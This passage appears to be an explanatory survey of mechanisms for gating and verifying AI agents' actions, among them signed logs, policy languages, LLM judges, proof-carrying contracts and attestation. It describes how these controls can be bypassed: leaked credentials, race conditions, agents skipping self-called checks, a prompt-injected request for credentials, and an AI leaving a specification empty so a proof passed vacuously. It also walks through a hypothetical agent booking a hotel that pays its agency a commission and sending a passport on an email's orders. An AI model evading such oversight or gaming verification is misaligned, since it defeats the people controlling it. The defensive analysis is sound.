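If the agent had the bank password, it could pay the invoice without calling the gate. The gate would then fail Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses this by separating the system into four components. The planner, which contains the AI, proposes actions, and the gateway allows or denies them. The effector, the only component with credentials that can change anything, carries out the allowed actions. The recorder keeps a signed log.

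They prove a lemma about this arrangement, which assumes the following:

- Only the effector's credentials can make a lasting change inside a declared boundary, such as the company's payment system.
- Before each change, the effector sends a description to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
- The recorder's signing key is safe.

Every change inside the boundary has a log entry that the recorder signed before the change took effect. This is because every change needs the effector's credentials and so must go through the effector. The effector waits for the recorder's acknowledgement before making each change, and only the recorder can produce a valid one.

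The lemma shows that no action takes effect without a record, but it doesn't show that the gateway approved the action, because its assumptions don't include the gateway. A faulty effector could record a payment that the gateway had denied, receive an acknowledgement of the record, and pay. To block unapproved actions, the effector must also refuse every request that lacks a signed approval from the gateway. The design requires this, but the lemma doesn't cover it.

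The experiments have the same limitation. Rhodes and Kang simulated attacks in which the effector wrote data without the gateway's approval, and their validator rejected the resulting log in all 10,000 trials. But the validator inspects the log after the writes happen, so it detected them but did not prevent them. Rhodes and Kang describe the results as confirming the mechanism, not a security property.

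As worded, the lemma also covers only lasting changes to data, but the assumption it is meant to support includes outside effects such as sending an email. So the company would also have to give the effector exclusive control of the email account.

The most practical weakness is a leaked credential. An old password in a configuration file or a company card number in the agent's mailbox would give the agent a way around the effector, and the lemma's first assumption would be false. The paper's main theorem makes this dependence explicit. It limits the chance that an attacker can get the validator to accept an execution that broke the rules:

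chance of false acceptance ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + chance of an unrecorded change + chance of an undeclared input + chance of a clock error

Stronger cryptography reduces only the first term. The other three depend on how well the company runs its systems, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them.

A root of trust could help with the second term. The company could keep the bank key in a security chip and use remote attestation to release it only to a machine running the approved effector. He and Yu's system reduces the damage from a leak by creating a temporary credential after each approval, limited to one action, one target and a short time. A thief who stole the credential for the 1,800-euro payment could not use it to pay somebody else.

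In a prototype on a single computer, the gateway and recorder added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, a delay few people would notice in a payment. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, which built the prototype. They have not yet reported tests across several machines.

### When the facts change after the check

The purchase order may be open when the checker evaluates the payment but closed by the time the bank receives it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Asking a person for approval makes the problem worse, because the checker may evaluate a request on Friday that the finance manager approves on Monday.

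Rhodes and Kang address part of the problem. In their design, every action needs a contract that states whom the agent acts for, what it may do and until when. The validator requires the contract to be valid both at the start of the run and when the recorder logs the action. If the company withdraws the agent's authority between the approval and the log entry, the action fails validation. But the second check covers only the agent's authority, so it would not detect a change to the purchase order.

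He and Yu allow an approval to require that the facts be checked again. In their example, an agent wants to shut down a cloud server that appears to be unused. The approval covers only that server for a limited time and may require another check of the server's traffic when the agent executes the shutdown.

A second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose two agents ask to pay the same invoice at almost the same time. The checker finds the purchase order open both times and approves both requests, so the company pays the supplier twice, for a total of 3,600 euros. Rhodes and Kang require changes to the same resource to happen in a definite order, but that doesn't make the checker look again before the second payment. The company could solve this by having the checker confirm that the purchase order is open and reserve it in the same database transaction. The checker would then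 find the order already reserved when it handled the second request. This works for facts in the company's own database, but the company can't lock facts outside it, such as who controls the supplier's bank account.

### Separate checks and combined policies

Checking only an agent's bank transactions doesn't protect the files it reads or the emails it sends. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore put checks at four boundaries: the prompts that go into the model, the tools it calls, the data it retrieves, and the context, which is the stored state of the conversation. At each boundary, the caller signs the operation, its arguments and the name of the policy that applies. The receiver verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and then checks the operation against the policy.

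In one example, a user asks an agent to read some financial documents and email a summary. One document contains hidden instructions to steal passwords. The model follows them and requests a file called credentials.db. The request has a valid signature because it comes from the agent, but the file tool rejects it because its policy denies any path containing the word "credential".

The design depends on enforcement code that cannot be bypassed, which Rajagopalan and Rao explicitly assume. By default, this code is a library inside the same process as the agent's application. They assume that an attacker who controls the application still cannot avoid the framework's interfaces or corrupt the library's memory. This is a demanding assumption, because code in one process normally shares memory and network access. They reply that the receiver also checks each request. That helps when the receiver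 uses the same system, but an outside bank that accepts an ordinary password would not notice that a request had skipped the library.

The checks are also only partly independent. They run separately, so an attacker who disables one does not disable the others. But they all fetch keys and policies from the same central services and use similar code, so a wrong policy or a bug in that code could affect every boundary at once.

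#### How MAPL combines rules

The policies are in MAPL, a language that lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as spending limits. When several policies apply to a request, MAPL combines them as follows:

- It allows a resource only if every policy allows it.
- It denies a resource if any policy denies it.
- It applies the tightest version of each constraint.

Suppose the company allows payments up to 5,000 euros, the finance department up to 2,000, and the payment tool up to 10,000 but only to registered suppliers. The combined policy allows up to 2,000 euros to registered suppliers. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never widen what an agent may do, so a team in a large organisation can add its own restrictions without accidentally removing the company's. This guarantee doesn't protect against missing policies, which MAPL treats as imposing no constraints.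 If someone deleted the payment tool's policy, the restriction to registered suppliers would disappear.

MAPL can also require proof that an earlier step took place. When a tool finishes, it signs a statement that it has done so. The paper's term for this statement is "attestation", though the statement doesn't identify the software a machine is running. In one example, the email tool works only after the report tool has signed a statement that the report is done. The company could similarly require a signed goods receipt before a payment.

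The paper claims that MAPL needs about log M + N policies for M users and N resources, instead of the M × N that older systems need. The log M term seems to confuse the number of policies that apply to one user with the total number needed for all users. If 10,000 employees work in teams of ten, with ten teams to a department and ten departments to a division, only four levels of policy apply to each employee. But the company has 1,111 teams, departments, divisions and headquarters that might each need a policy. Older systems also rarely need a rule for every pair of user and resource, because administrators can assign permissions to roles.

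Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases without blocking anything legitimate. The cases covered 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across frameworks. Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, developed the system. The result depends on policies that already prohibit what the attacker wants, so the paper's claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography is too strong. For example, a fraudster who gets onto the supplier register can send an invoice for 1,800 euros against an open order without breaking any cryptography.

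#### Rule engines already in use

Companies used rule engines long before AI agents. According to Yang, Open Policy Agent is the usual choice for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Administrators write the policies as code, and Kubernetes checks an operation against them before allowing it.

Amazon's Cedar, another widely used policy language, allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. He and Yu describe how Cedar's tools translate policies into logical formulas that a solver can analyse, and how its developers used Lean, a proof checker, to establish properties of the engine. A company could use such a solver to check whether any possible request would let the agent pay more than 2,000 euros. This is stronger evidence than a set of test payments because it covers every amount.

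Rajagopalan and Rao, whose system competes with Cedar, object that Cedar can't require cryptographic proof that an earlier step finished. A Cedar policy can require that goods have arrived, for example, but Cedar has to trust the application's report that they have. The objection is fair, but a company could solve the problem by verifying a signed goods receipt before the application reports the arrival to Cedar.

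### Can fixed rules recognise a harmful action?

The rules so far concern amounts, names and file paths. Yang argues that such rules miss whole classes of threat. Lexical threats contain a recognisable pattern, such as a command that deletes every file on a machine. Semantic threats look like legitimate actions but differ from them in purpose, destination or content. For example, an engineer may read a stored password to repair a program, and a thief may use the same command to steal the password.

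Yang assembled 189 realistic actions to test AgentTrust's 170 rules on cases they had not been written for, and an independent person relabelled the actions as a check. The rules gave the right verdict on 48 percent. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud systems, using separate examples of similar threats, and compared the new rules with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 acting as a judge.

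| Kind of action | Yang's label | Original rules | With extra rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that gain a lasting foothold | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and settings | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Software build systems | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
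| Software packages | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The judge did much better overall, and two other strong models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored almost as well, at 84 percent each. The original rules allowed or only warned about 53 percent of the dangerous actions, compared with 1 to 5 percent for these three judges.

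The results are less convincing as evidence that rules can never catch semantic threats. The extra rules raised scores in two of the five semantic categories, by 13 points for network traffic and 12 for build systems, although Yang says they improved none. They also reduced the share of missed dangerous actions from 53 to 33 percent. Each category has about 24 actions on average, so a single action changes a score by roughly 4 points.

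The theoretical argument also has a gap. If a harmless and a harmful command are identical, neither a rule nor a language model can distinguish them by reading only the command. The model needs further information, such as where the data is going or what task the user set, and a fixed rule can often use the same information. The rule for the purchasing agent, for example, compares an invoice with the supplier register and the open orders rather than searching it for suspicious words. A better conclusion from Yang's experiment is that lists of known bad patterns work poorly on unfamiliar actions. A rule that permits only a narrow set of actions has a different weakness, because it refuses many legitimate ones.

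On 630 more familiar actions, the rules were right 95 percent of the time and the best judge alone was right 91 percent of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 98 percent, when the judge could make the rules' verdict stricter but not more lenient. The share of dangerous actions missed also fell from 6.1 to 0.9 percent.

AgentTrust also turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules, so it can handle similar cases later without calling the judge. This saves money but fits poorly with a chain of trust, because the changed rules file no longer matches the hash that somebody approved. Either a person would have to review and sign each new rule, or the company would have to trust the judge to write its policy.

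### A check that the agent calls itself

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a checker that relies more heavily on learned estimates. TrustBench prompts an agent to state its confidence, then adjusts that figure based on how well the agent's past confidence matched a language model's assessments of its work. The adjusted confidence counts for 30 percent of the total score, and other checks, such as whether a medical recommendation cites a trusted source, count for 70 percent. TrustBench blocks an action with a low score or sends it to a person.

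Sharma and colleagues report that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87 percent, with a typical delay of less than 200 milliseconds. They took outputs already identified as harmful and measured how many remained with the check on. The outputs came from medical, financial and factual question sets, so most of the "actions" were answers to questions. This method measures how many harmful outputs the check catches but not how many good ones it blocks, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. They say that agents still completed most of their tasks, but give no figure.

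TrustBench is also a tool that the agent calls before it acts. One passage describes it as intercepting requests, but the paper mainly presents it as something that agents "actively invoke". This may work well for an honest agent that makes mistakes, but an agent that has followed hidden instructions in an invoice could skip the call unless the company also puts TrustBench in a gate the agent can't avoid.

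### Exact limits and learned estimates

A learned estimate can't enforce a limit exactly, even in a gate that no action can bypass. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* for systems that control batteries, buildings and power plants. In their design, an AI drafts several steps at once. An exact verifier simulates them and stops at the first one that breaks a physical limit. A learned estimate then judges whether the steps that passed are cheap enough to be worth taking. If not, a slower conventional program chooses the next step.

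The invoice illustrates the argument for keeping the two checks separate. Suppose a model estimates a scanned invoice's total to within 50 euros. If the true total is 2,030 euros, the model may estimate 1,990, and the gate would approve a payment over the 2,000-euro limit. Any imperfect estimate has this problem near the limit, and an attacker can target those cases. An exact comparison of the true amount with the limit avoids the problem, however bad the AI's proposals are.

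Zhou and colleagues conclude that a learned estimate cannot also serve as the gate. Their argument applies only to estimates without a safety margin. If the estimate were never off by more than 50 euros, the company could lower the threshold from 2,000 to 1,950 euros. No invoice above 2,000 would then pass, although the gate would refuse some invoices between 1,900 and 2,000. But nobody has a guaranteed maximum error for a language model that judges whether an invoice is fraudulent.

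The experiments support the separation. One language model broke the battery's limits in 98 percent of runs when its plans went directly into effect, and in none when the verifier checked them first. An attacker with full knowledge of the system couldn't cause a violation either, but the system fell back on the conventional program at every step and lost all its speed advantage. With a more useful model, the design scheduled power plants almost three times as fast as the conventional program alone, at about 2 percent higher cost.

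These guarantees hold inside the simulation that the verifier uses. A company can check exactly whether an amount is below 2,000 euros, but it has no exact test for fraud. Fixed rules should set the outer limits, and learned checkers should only add refusals. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, optional checks by language models can't override a refusal by the policy. Yang uses the same arrangement for familiar actions, but lets the learned checker overrule the rules on unfamiliar ones, where the rules raised false alarms about 22 percent of harmless actions. This improves accuracy, but a mistaken checker can then approve an action that a rule prohibits.

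### When the action is a program

A checker can check a payment exactly with a few comparisons. If the agent submits a program, the checker may have to predict everything the program could do. Pérez-Acle proved that no finite set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The theorem assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. It holds even when the checker has the program's code and an exact statement of the requirement.

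What a gate can enforce on an uncertified program depends on the requirement. If the requirement is a prohibition, such as "never make a payment", someone watching the program will eventually see any violation. A gate that controls the payment function can therefore let the program run and stop it when it tries to pay. This works without predicting what the program will do, provided the program has no other way to pay.

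Watching a program run doesn't work for checking confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as producing the same output whatever a secret value is. Running the program with two different secrets and comparing the outputs could test for a leak, but outputs that match so far may differ later, and if one run has produced more output than the other, the slower run may still catch up. Watching also can't show that a program has broken a requirement to eventually answer every request, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

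A deadline makes all of these requirements checkable. For most companies, "answer within ten seconds" is also a more useful rule than "answer eventually".

A checker can approve only safe programs by requiring a restricted language, though it will also reject some safe programs written outside that language. The company might accept only programs in a language that can read purchase orders and add up numbers but has no function for payments or network access. The checker can quickly confirm that a program uses only this language, and any program that does is certain not to make a payment. For a program outside the language, the company could leave the agent that submitted it to find evidence that it is safe, since checking that evidence may be quick even when finding it is very hard.

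## Can an AI be required to prove that its action is safe?

A checker that must determine on its own whether a program is safe may never finish. Proof-carrying code leaves that work to the program's supplier. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes the method for an operating system running a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory the program may use. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula set out the general method in 1997.

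A formal proof is a list of steps in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking the steps is usually much easier than finding them. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but anyone can confirm that it isn't prime with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. A kernel that requires a safety proof with each program doesn't need to know who wrote the program, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on its source. The kernel refuses any program without a valid proof, even if the program happens to be safe.

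### Trusting a proof from an untrusted AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using this method to control AI systems far more capable than people. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check proofs. People could therefore demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, and check it without knowing whether the AI means well. They would have to trust the specification that defines "safe", the small proof checker and the hardware it runs on, but not the AI.

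Tegmark and Omohundro describe "provable contracts", in which secure hardware inside a device checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the device performs it. A drone would not take off without a proof of safety, and a data centre's chips would not run an uncertified program. Further contracts would control who may change the first ones, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They expected AI to make it routine to write code that meets the specification and to prove that it does. These were the hard steps in 2023. Engineers had managed both for seL4, a small operating system kernel, but with enormous effort.

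They write that hostile AIs will very likely find a vulnerability if no safety proof exists. This is a weak point in their argument, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. The claim that an AI can't prove a falsehood also assumes that the checker has no soundness bug, an error that would let it accept a false statement.

### A contract for a family trip

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes how an agent could supply a proof with every tool call. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that is its only connection to the outside world. The Airlock carries out a call only if the agent attaches a correct proof that the call complies with the contract. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running.

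In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The contract has three constraints that must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

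The Airlock holds the passport and 300 euros for the agency's fee. If the agent proves that it has a visa and bookings for all three nights, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the job is unfinished after 30 days, the family gets the 300 euros back.

No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties agree in advance on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records the rating, and a second request with the same evidence returns the same number.

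The agent then behaves rather badly:

1. It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the constraints would hold, and the Airlock refuses.
2. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, so the Belvedere remains out of reach.
3. It asks about Hotel Aurora, gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros with a valid proof.
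4. An email tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries, and the Airlock refuses because the address is not the consulate's.
5. It asks for the agency's fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. Once the agent has the visa and all three bookings, the Airlock pays the 300 euros.

The calls fail because the agent would have to prove statements that are false, so the Airlock does not have to detect the conflict of interest or the fraudulent email.

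### How the Airlock decides what the agent must prove

The contract describes the system by its state, which is what the tools would report at a given moment about spending, ratings, bookings and the passport. The agent may see only part of this state. For example, it can see that the Airlock holds a passport, but not what the passport contains.

Each tool has a model that lists the states that could occur while the tool runs. These include half-finished states, such as a payment in progress, and states caused by somebody else, such as a room that the hotel has cancelled. The model may include states that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do.

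When the agent requests a call, the Airlock combines the constraints, the tool's model and the agent's view into a statement called the obligation. The agent must prove that two things are true of every state that satisfies the constraints and matches what the agent can see:

- The tool's model allows at least one outcome.
- Every outcome that the model allows satisfies the constraints.

For the Aurora booking, the agent sees that it has spent nothing and that the hotel is rated 8. In the model, recorded spending can rise to at most 900 euros, below 2,000. The only new booking is at a hotel rated above 7, and the passport stays where it is. The obligation is therefore true, and the proof is short. For the Belvedere, the model includes an outcome in which the agent has a room at a hotel rated 5, so the obligation is false.

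Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a model could allow no outcomes for some unusual call. "Every outcome satisfies the constraints" would then be true automatically, and the agent could make the call with no guarantee about its effects.

It also matters that the Airlock writes the obligation, because an agent that chose which statement to prove could submit a valid proof that 260 is less than 2,000 and leave out the hotel's rating.

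Finding a proof takes time, and the facts may change meanwhile. While the Airlock waits, it repeatedly runs a control routine that takes new readings and can end the contract before the deadline passes. The agent states how many runs of this routine its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state that could arise during them. The Airlock discards the proof if the routine has run more times than that, or if another of the agent's calls has run since the agent's view was last current. This would prevent the double payment described earlier, in which two requests relied on the same open purchase order, provided both requests went through one Airlock and the contract prohibited paying an order twice.

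### What the guarantee depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once the contract has started, its constraints hold at every moment until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The argument goes step by step:

1. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraints.
2. Before each call, the checker accepts a proof of the obligation, so the obligation is true.
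3. Every outcome in the tool's model therefore satisfies the constraints.
4. The model includes every state that really occurs during the call, so those states satisfy the constraints too.
5. The next operation starts in the state where this one ended, and the argument repeats.

The control routine needs no new proof each time, because a proof done in advance shows that it always preserves the constraints. Further theorems about the end of the contract show that the agency gets its fee only if the goal held when payment began, and that either payment or termination begins by the deadline. The theorems rest on seven assumptions.

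| Assumption | Meaning | How it might fail on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets through a false proof about the Belvedere |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that can happen during a call | Recorded spending rises by more than the price of the booking |
| Initialisation and control | The control routine starts the contract within its constraints and keeps it there | The routine waits too long before the deadline |
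| Execution integrity | The Airlock works as described and runs the same call that it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The hotel charges a fee that no record shows |
| Adequacy | Keeping the formal terms gives the parties what they wanted | The agent books hotels in three different cities |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own account with the hotel |

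None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions or intelligence. This is the design's main strength, because the family can examine the Airlock and the tools once and then hire any agent. But several assumptions concern hotels, banks and email services that the family does not control. If a bank promises to reject charges above the approved amount, for instance, the guarantee depends on the bank keeping its promise. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties prove each assumption, name a party who answers for it, monitor it, or accept the risk.

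Adequacy is the assumption most likely to cause trouble, as the travel contract shows. Its formal goal requires a booking for each of three nights but doesn't specify a place, so the agent could earn the fee by booking hotels in three different cities. The budget also offers little protection. The agent could spend 900 euros on each of the first two nights and have 200 left for the third. If no suitable hotel is that cheap, the contract expires. The family gets its 300 euros back but presumably still owes 1,800 for the rooms, even though every constraint held.

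Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which the flight and the hotel each meet the requirements but their dates don't match. They suggest that AI systems could search for such outcomes before the parties sign. They have not yet tested whether people can write adequate contracts, whether agents can find the proofs in time, or how much this would cost.

### When is a proof better than a rule engine?

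Each refusal in the travel example depends on one or two comparisons, such as whether 5 is at least 7. An ordinary rule engine could make these comparisons without any proof from the agent. The example therefore explains the design well but isn't evidence that the design needs proofs.

Ciliberto and colleagues consider harder cases. It is easy to state that a car must not crash, but very hard to write rules for when braking or steering is safe. With proof-carrying calls, the rule writers need only state the goal and model the car. The AI must then prove that a particular manoeuvre is safe in the current situation. A more capable AI can justify more complicated manoeuvres without any change to the checker. In principle this is an advantage, but a car may have to brake long before the AI finds a proof.

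In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent express its action in logical formulas. A solver inside the trusted computing base then decides whether the action is consistent with the safety rules. The formal check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. It stopped every attack and raised no false alarms in two test scenarios, one about bank transfers and the other about stealing a company's data.

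They object to proof-carrying code because a proof written by an AI may not match the action the machine carries out. This would be a serious flaw, but the Airlock avoids it, provided execution integrity holds, by writing the obligation for the exact call it is about to run. Their own design relies on a solver, which is usually a much larger program than a proof checker because it has to search for an answer, and a fault in it could let a forbidden action through. For a rule as simple as the purchasing agent's, a few comparisons are easier to trust than either a solver or a proof checker.

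### Proving the gate safe once

If the rules are simple enough for the gate to apply by itself, engineers can prove in advance that the gate always applies them. Moon and Varshney did this in *Containment Verification* (May 2026) for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. They make no assumptions about the AI, so the proof has to show that the framework produces only permitted effects for any sequence of actions the AI could send.

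The framework accepts four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof compares an abstract description of the framework, which states the safe behaviour, with a detailed one, which describes how the framework operates. It shows that the two start in matching states and that every step in the detailed description matches a safe step in the abstract one. By induction, the detailed version never takes an unsafe step.

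Moon and Varshney wrote both descriptions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified code into Python. Verifying each path through the framework took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The agent supplies no proofs while it works, which avoids the delay of proof-carrying calls. But the agent can do only what the fixed rules allow, even if it could prove that some other action was harmless.

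The guarantee covers only the modelled interface, so every outside effect has to pass through it. If the agent can also run Python code directly, the theorem doesn't cover what that code does. A very broad action such as "run any shell command" would make the theorem nearly worthless, because the framework would correctly pass on whatever command the AI chose. The rule about files can fail if the formal model treats a file's location as text, because a link inside the workspace could lead the agent to a file outside it.

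In Moon and Varshney's experiment, AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. Each specification went through three tests. The code had to be well formed, and two altered versions of the proof had to fail, one with its content removed and one with a deliberate error. In one run, the AI could see the framework's code, found that the specification's template didn't fit the agent, and left the relevant record empty. A rule such as "every file on the list is in the workspace" is true of an empty list, so the verifier accepted the proof and all three tests passed, although nothing was monitoring that behaviour.

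Hiding the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property avoided this failure. But the case is a warning for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to have AI help with specifications, because a person reading "verified" in the results would not have known that the property was empty.

### Compressing the evidence into a certificate

The checker in these designs can see the facts it needs. But a bank that receives a payment order may not be allowed to see the company's purchase orders, and may not want to repeat a long calculation. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies an agreed policy.

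The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, so that an expression equals zero exactly when the policy holds. Gabbay's translation rules include these:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their expressions.
- "P or Q" becomes the product of their expressions.

Suppose the payment must match the purchase order, and the supplier must be number 12 or number 31 on the register. The policy becomes:

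(payment − order)² + (supplier − 12)² × (supplier − 31)²

If the agent pays 1,800 euros to supplier 31 against an order for 1,800, both parts are zero and the payment is valid. If it pays 7,800 euros instead, the first part is (7,800 − 1,800)², or 36 million, and the payment is invalid. Since neither part can be negative, a violation in one can't cancel a violation in the other. A spending limit becomes a term that is 0 when the amount is within the limit and 1 otherwise.

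A longer calculation becomes a table in which each column points to the column it depends on. To support the claim that 2² = 4, the table also needs columns for 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1. A table with only the correct answer fails because it lacks the evidence for that answer.

#### Succinct and zero-knowledge proofs

A succinct proof that a calculation was done correctly is much shorter than the calculation and quick to check. Many succinct proof systems rely on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x. Two different polynomials of degree d, where d is the highest power of x, can have the same value at at most d points.

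The prover encodes its table in polynomials that satisfy a certain equation only if the table is correct. It then commits to the polynomials by publishing a short value that fixes them, much as a hash fixes a file. The verifier waits for this commitment before choosing a random point, and the prover then reveals the polynomials' values there. If the table is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, so they almost certainly differ at that point. With a degree of one million and 10^38 possible points, a false claim would pass with probability at most 1 in 10^32. The prover can instead compute the "random" point from a hash of its commitment, so the two parties don't need to exchange messages.

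A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The prover mixes in random values that hide the underlying data. The company could use such a proof to convince the bank that a payment matches an open order without revealing the order.

The formal proofs that the Airlock checks can establish that a call is safe in every state the agent can't rule out, while Gabbay's certificate establishes only that some data exist that satisfy the policy for this action. An agent could therefore commit fraud by inventing a purchase order for 7,800 euros and truthfully proving that the payment matches it. To prevent this, the bank would also need a signed hash of the company's real order book, and the policy would have to require that the order come from that book.

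The certificate also relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the compiler that translates the policy into arithmetic. Gabbay acknowledges that the certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. He doesn't report how much computation a proof takes, but producing such proofs generally takes far more than the original calculation. If the company runs the checker itself and can look up the order, a direct comparison is simpler.

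### Which harms can people state formally?

All of these proofs are about a description of the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this prevents them from giving strong guarantees about the harms people fear most from AI. Formal verification works on systems whose rules are completely known, and the rules of physics, chemistry and biology are not. Even if they were, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's body, which nobody can collect in enough detail.

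The objection applies to one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, in which a biochemical design system would release a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans, and machines that make DNA would also require such a proof. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the body's genetic material does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

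Omohundro replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that engineers rarely use formal methods today, but he expected much more powerful adversaries and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability over the next decade, so past experience might be a poor guide. He also defended the pattern in which an untrusted AI supplies a design with a proof and a trusted system checks the proof. The 2023 paper had already suggested starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

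This is a good answer to the complaint that proofs take too much work, since AI can reduce the work of finding them. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about biology, because a better prover can't supply missing facts about how a virus affects the lungs. In the same discussion, Omohundro conceded that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. Such an AI could act without a proof, since its actions would never pass through the gate that checks for one.

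Proofs are most useful where the harm is a change inside a computer system that the company controls, such as paying more than 2,000 euros, reading a file outside the workspace or sending a passport to the wrong address. In these cases, people can state the rule exactly, the gate can observe the relevant facts, and breaking the rule is more or less the harm itself. The same is true of some serious dangers, such as an AI copying its own weights to an outside server, provided the gate controls every connection.

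Machines such as cars and power plants are an intermediate case. Engineers have good models of braking distances and battery temperatures, and can add safety margins to cover the models' errors. A proof that a car will stop in time is valuable, but it holds only if the road is as dry as the model assumes.

Proofs help least when the harm depends on what people believe or on poorly understood biology. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee. A gate can ensure that an email goes only to an approved customer, but not that the email is honest. A contract can include such judgements by relying on an expert, as the travel contract does. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 8, but the proof would be valid even if flattering photos had misled the expert.

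The same substitution is possible for DNA. A synthesis machine could require a proof that an order matches nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences. This would stop someone from ordering a listed virus, but not a new one that resembles nothing on the list. If the machine instead required a proof that the DNA was harmless, it would have to reject every order, because nobody could supply that proof.

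## How can an outsider confirm which model and which checks produced an output?

The family in the travel example could rely on the Airlock because remote attestation confirmed which version of it was running. The purchasing company's bank is in a similar position. It receives an order to pay 1,800 euros and the company's assurance that an approved checker passed the payment, but it can't inspect the company's machine. The bank could use basic remote attestation to confirm which software the machine had loaded, but it also needs to know that this software produced this particular order.

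### Tying a signed statement to one output

An exchange that covers both could go as follows:

1. The company publishes the checker's source code. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, builds the program and computes the measurement that a TEE should report for it.
2. The company loads the checker into a TEE, which records the measurement of the program it actually received.
3. The bank sends a nonce, so that the company can't reuse an old answer.
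4. The checker examines the payment. It hashes the nonce, the request and its decision together and passes the hash to the TEE's attestation service.
5. The attestation service signs a document that contains the measurement and the hash.
6. The bank verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the chip maker or cloud provider. It compares the measurement with its own, and recomputes the hash from the nonce, the request and the decision.

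If the company runs a modified checker, the measurements differ. If someone changes 1,800 euros to 7,800 after the decision, the hashes differ.

The attestation service signs whatever hash the program supplies and doesn't verify what the hash represents. Jin, Duan and colleagues explain in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) that the recipient can rely on the hash because the program's code is public and hashes the real input and output. If the program let its operator choose the hash, the operator could obtain a genuine signature for any decision.

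Comparing against a published build also works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Compilers often insert dates or folder names, which change the measurement, so developers have to remove them first.

As with measured boot, a freshly signed document can contain an old measurement, so it can't show whether an intruder has corrupted the checker since the TEE loaded it. MITRE's draft specification, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation of running software as "largely undefined".

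### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues used such an exchange for guardrails, programs that screen an AI agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. A developer who offers an agent online may advertise a guardrail but never switch it on, and users cannot tell. The developer could publish the whole agent, but its prompts may be trade secrets.

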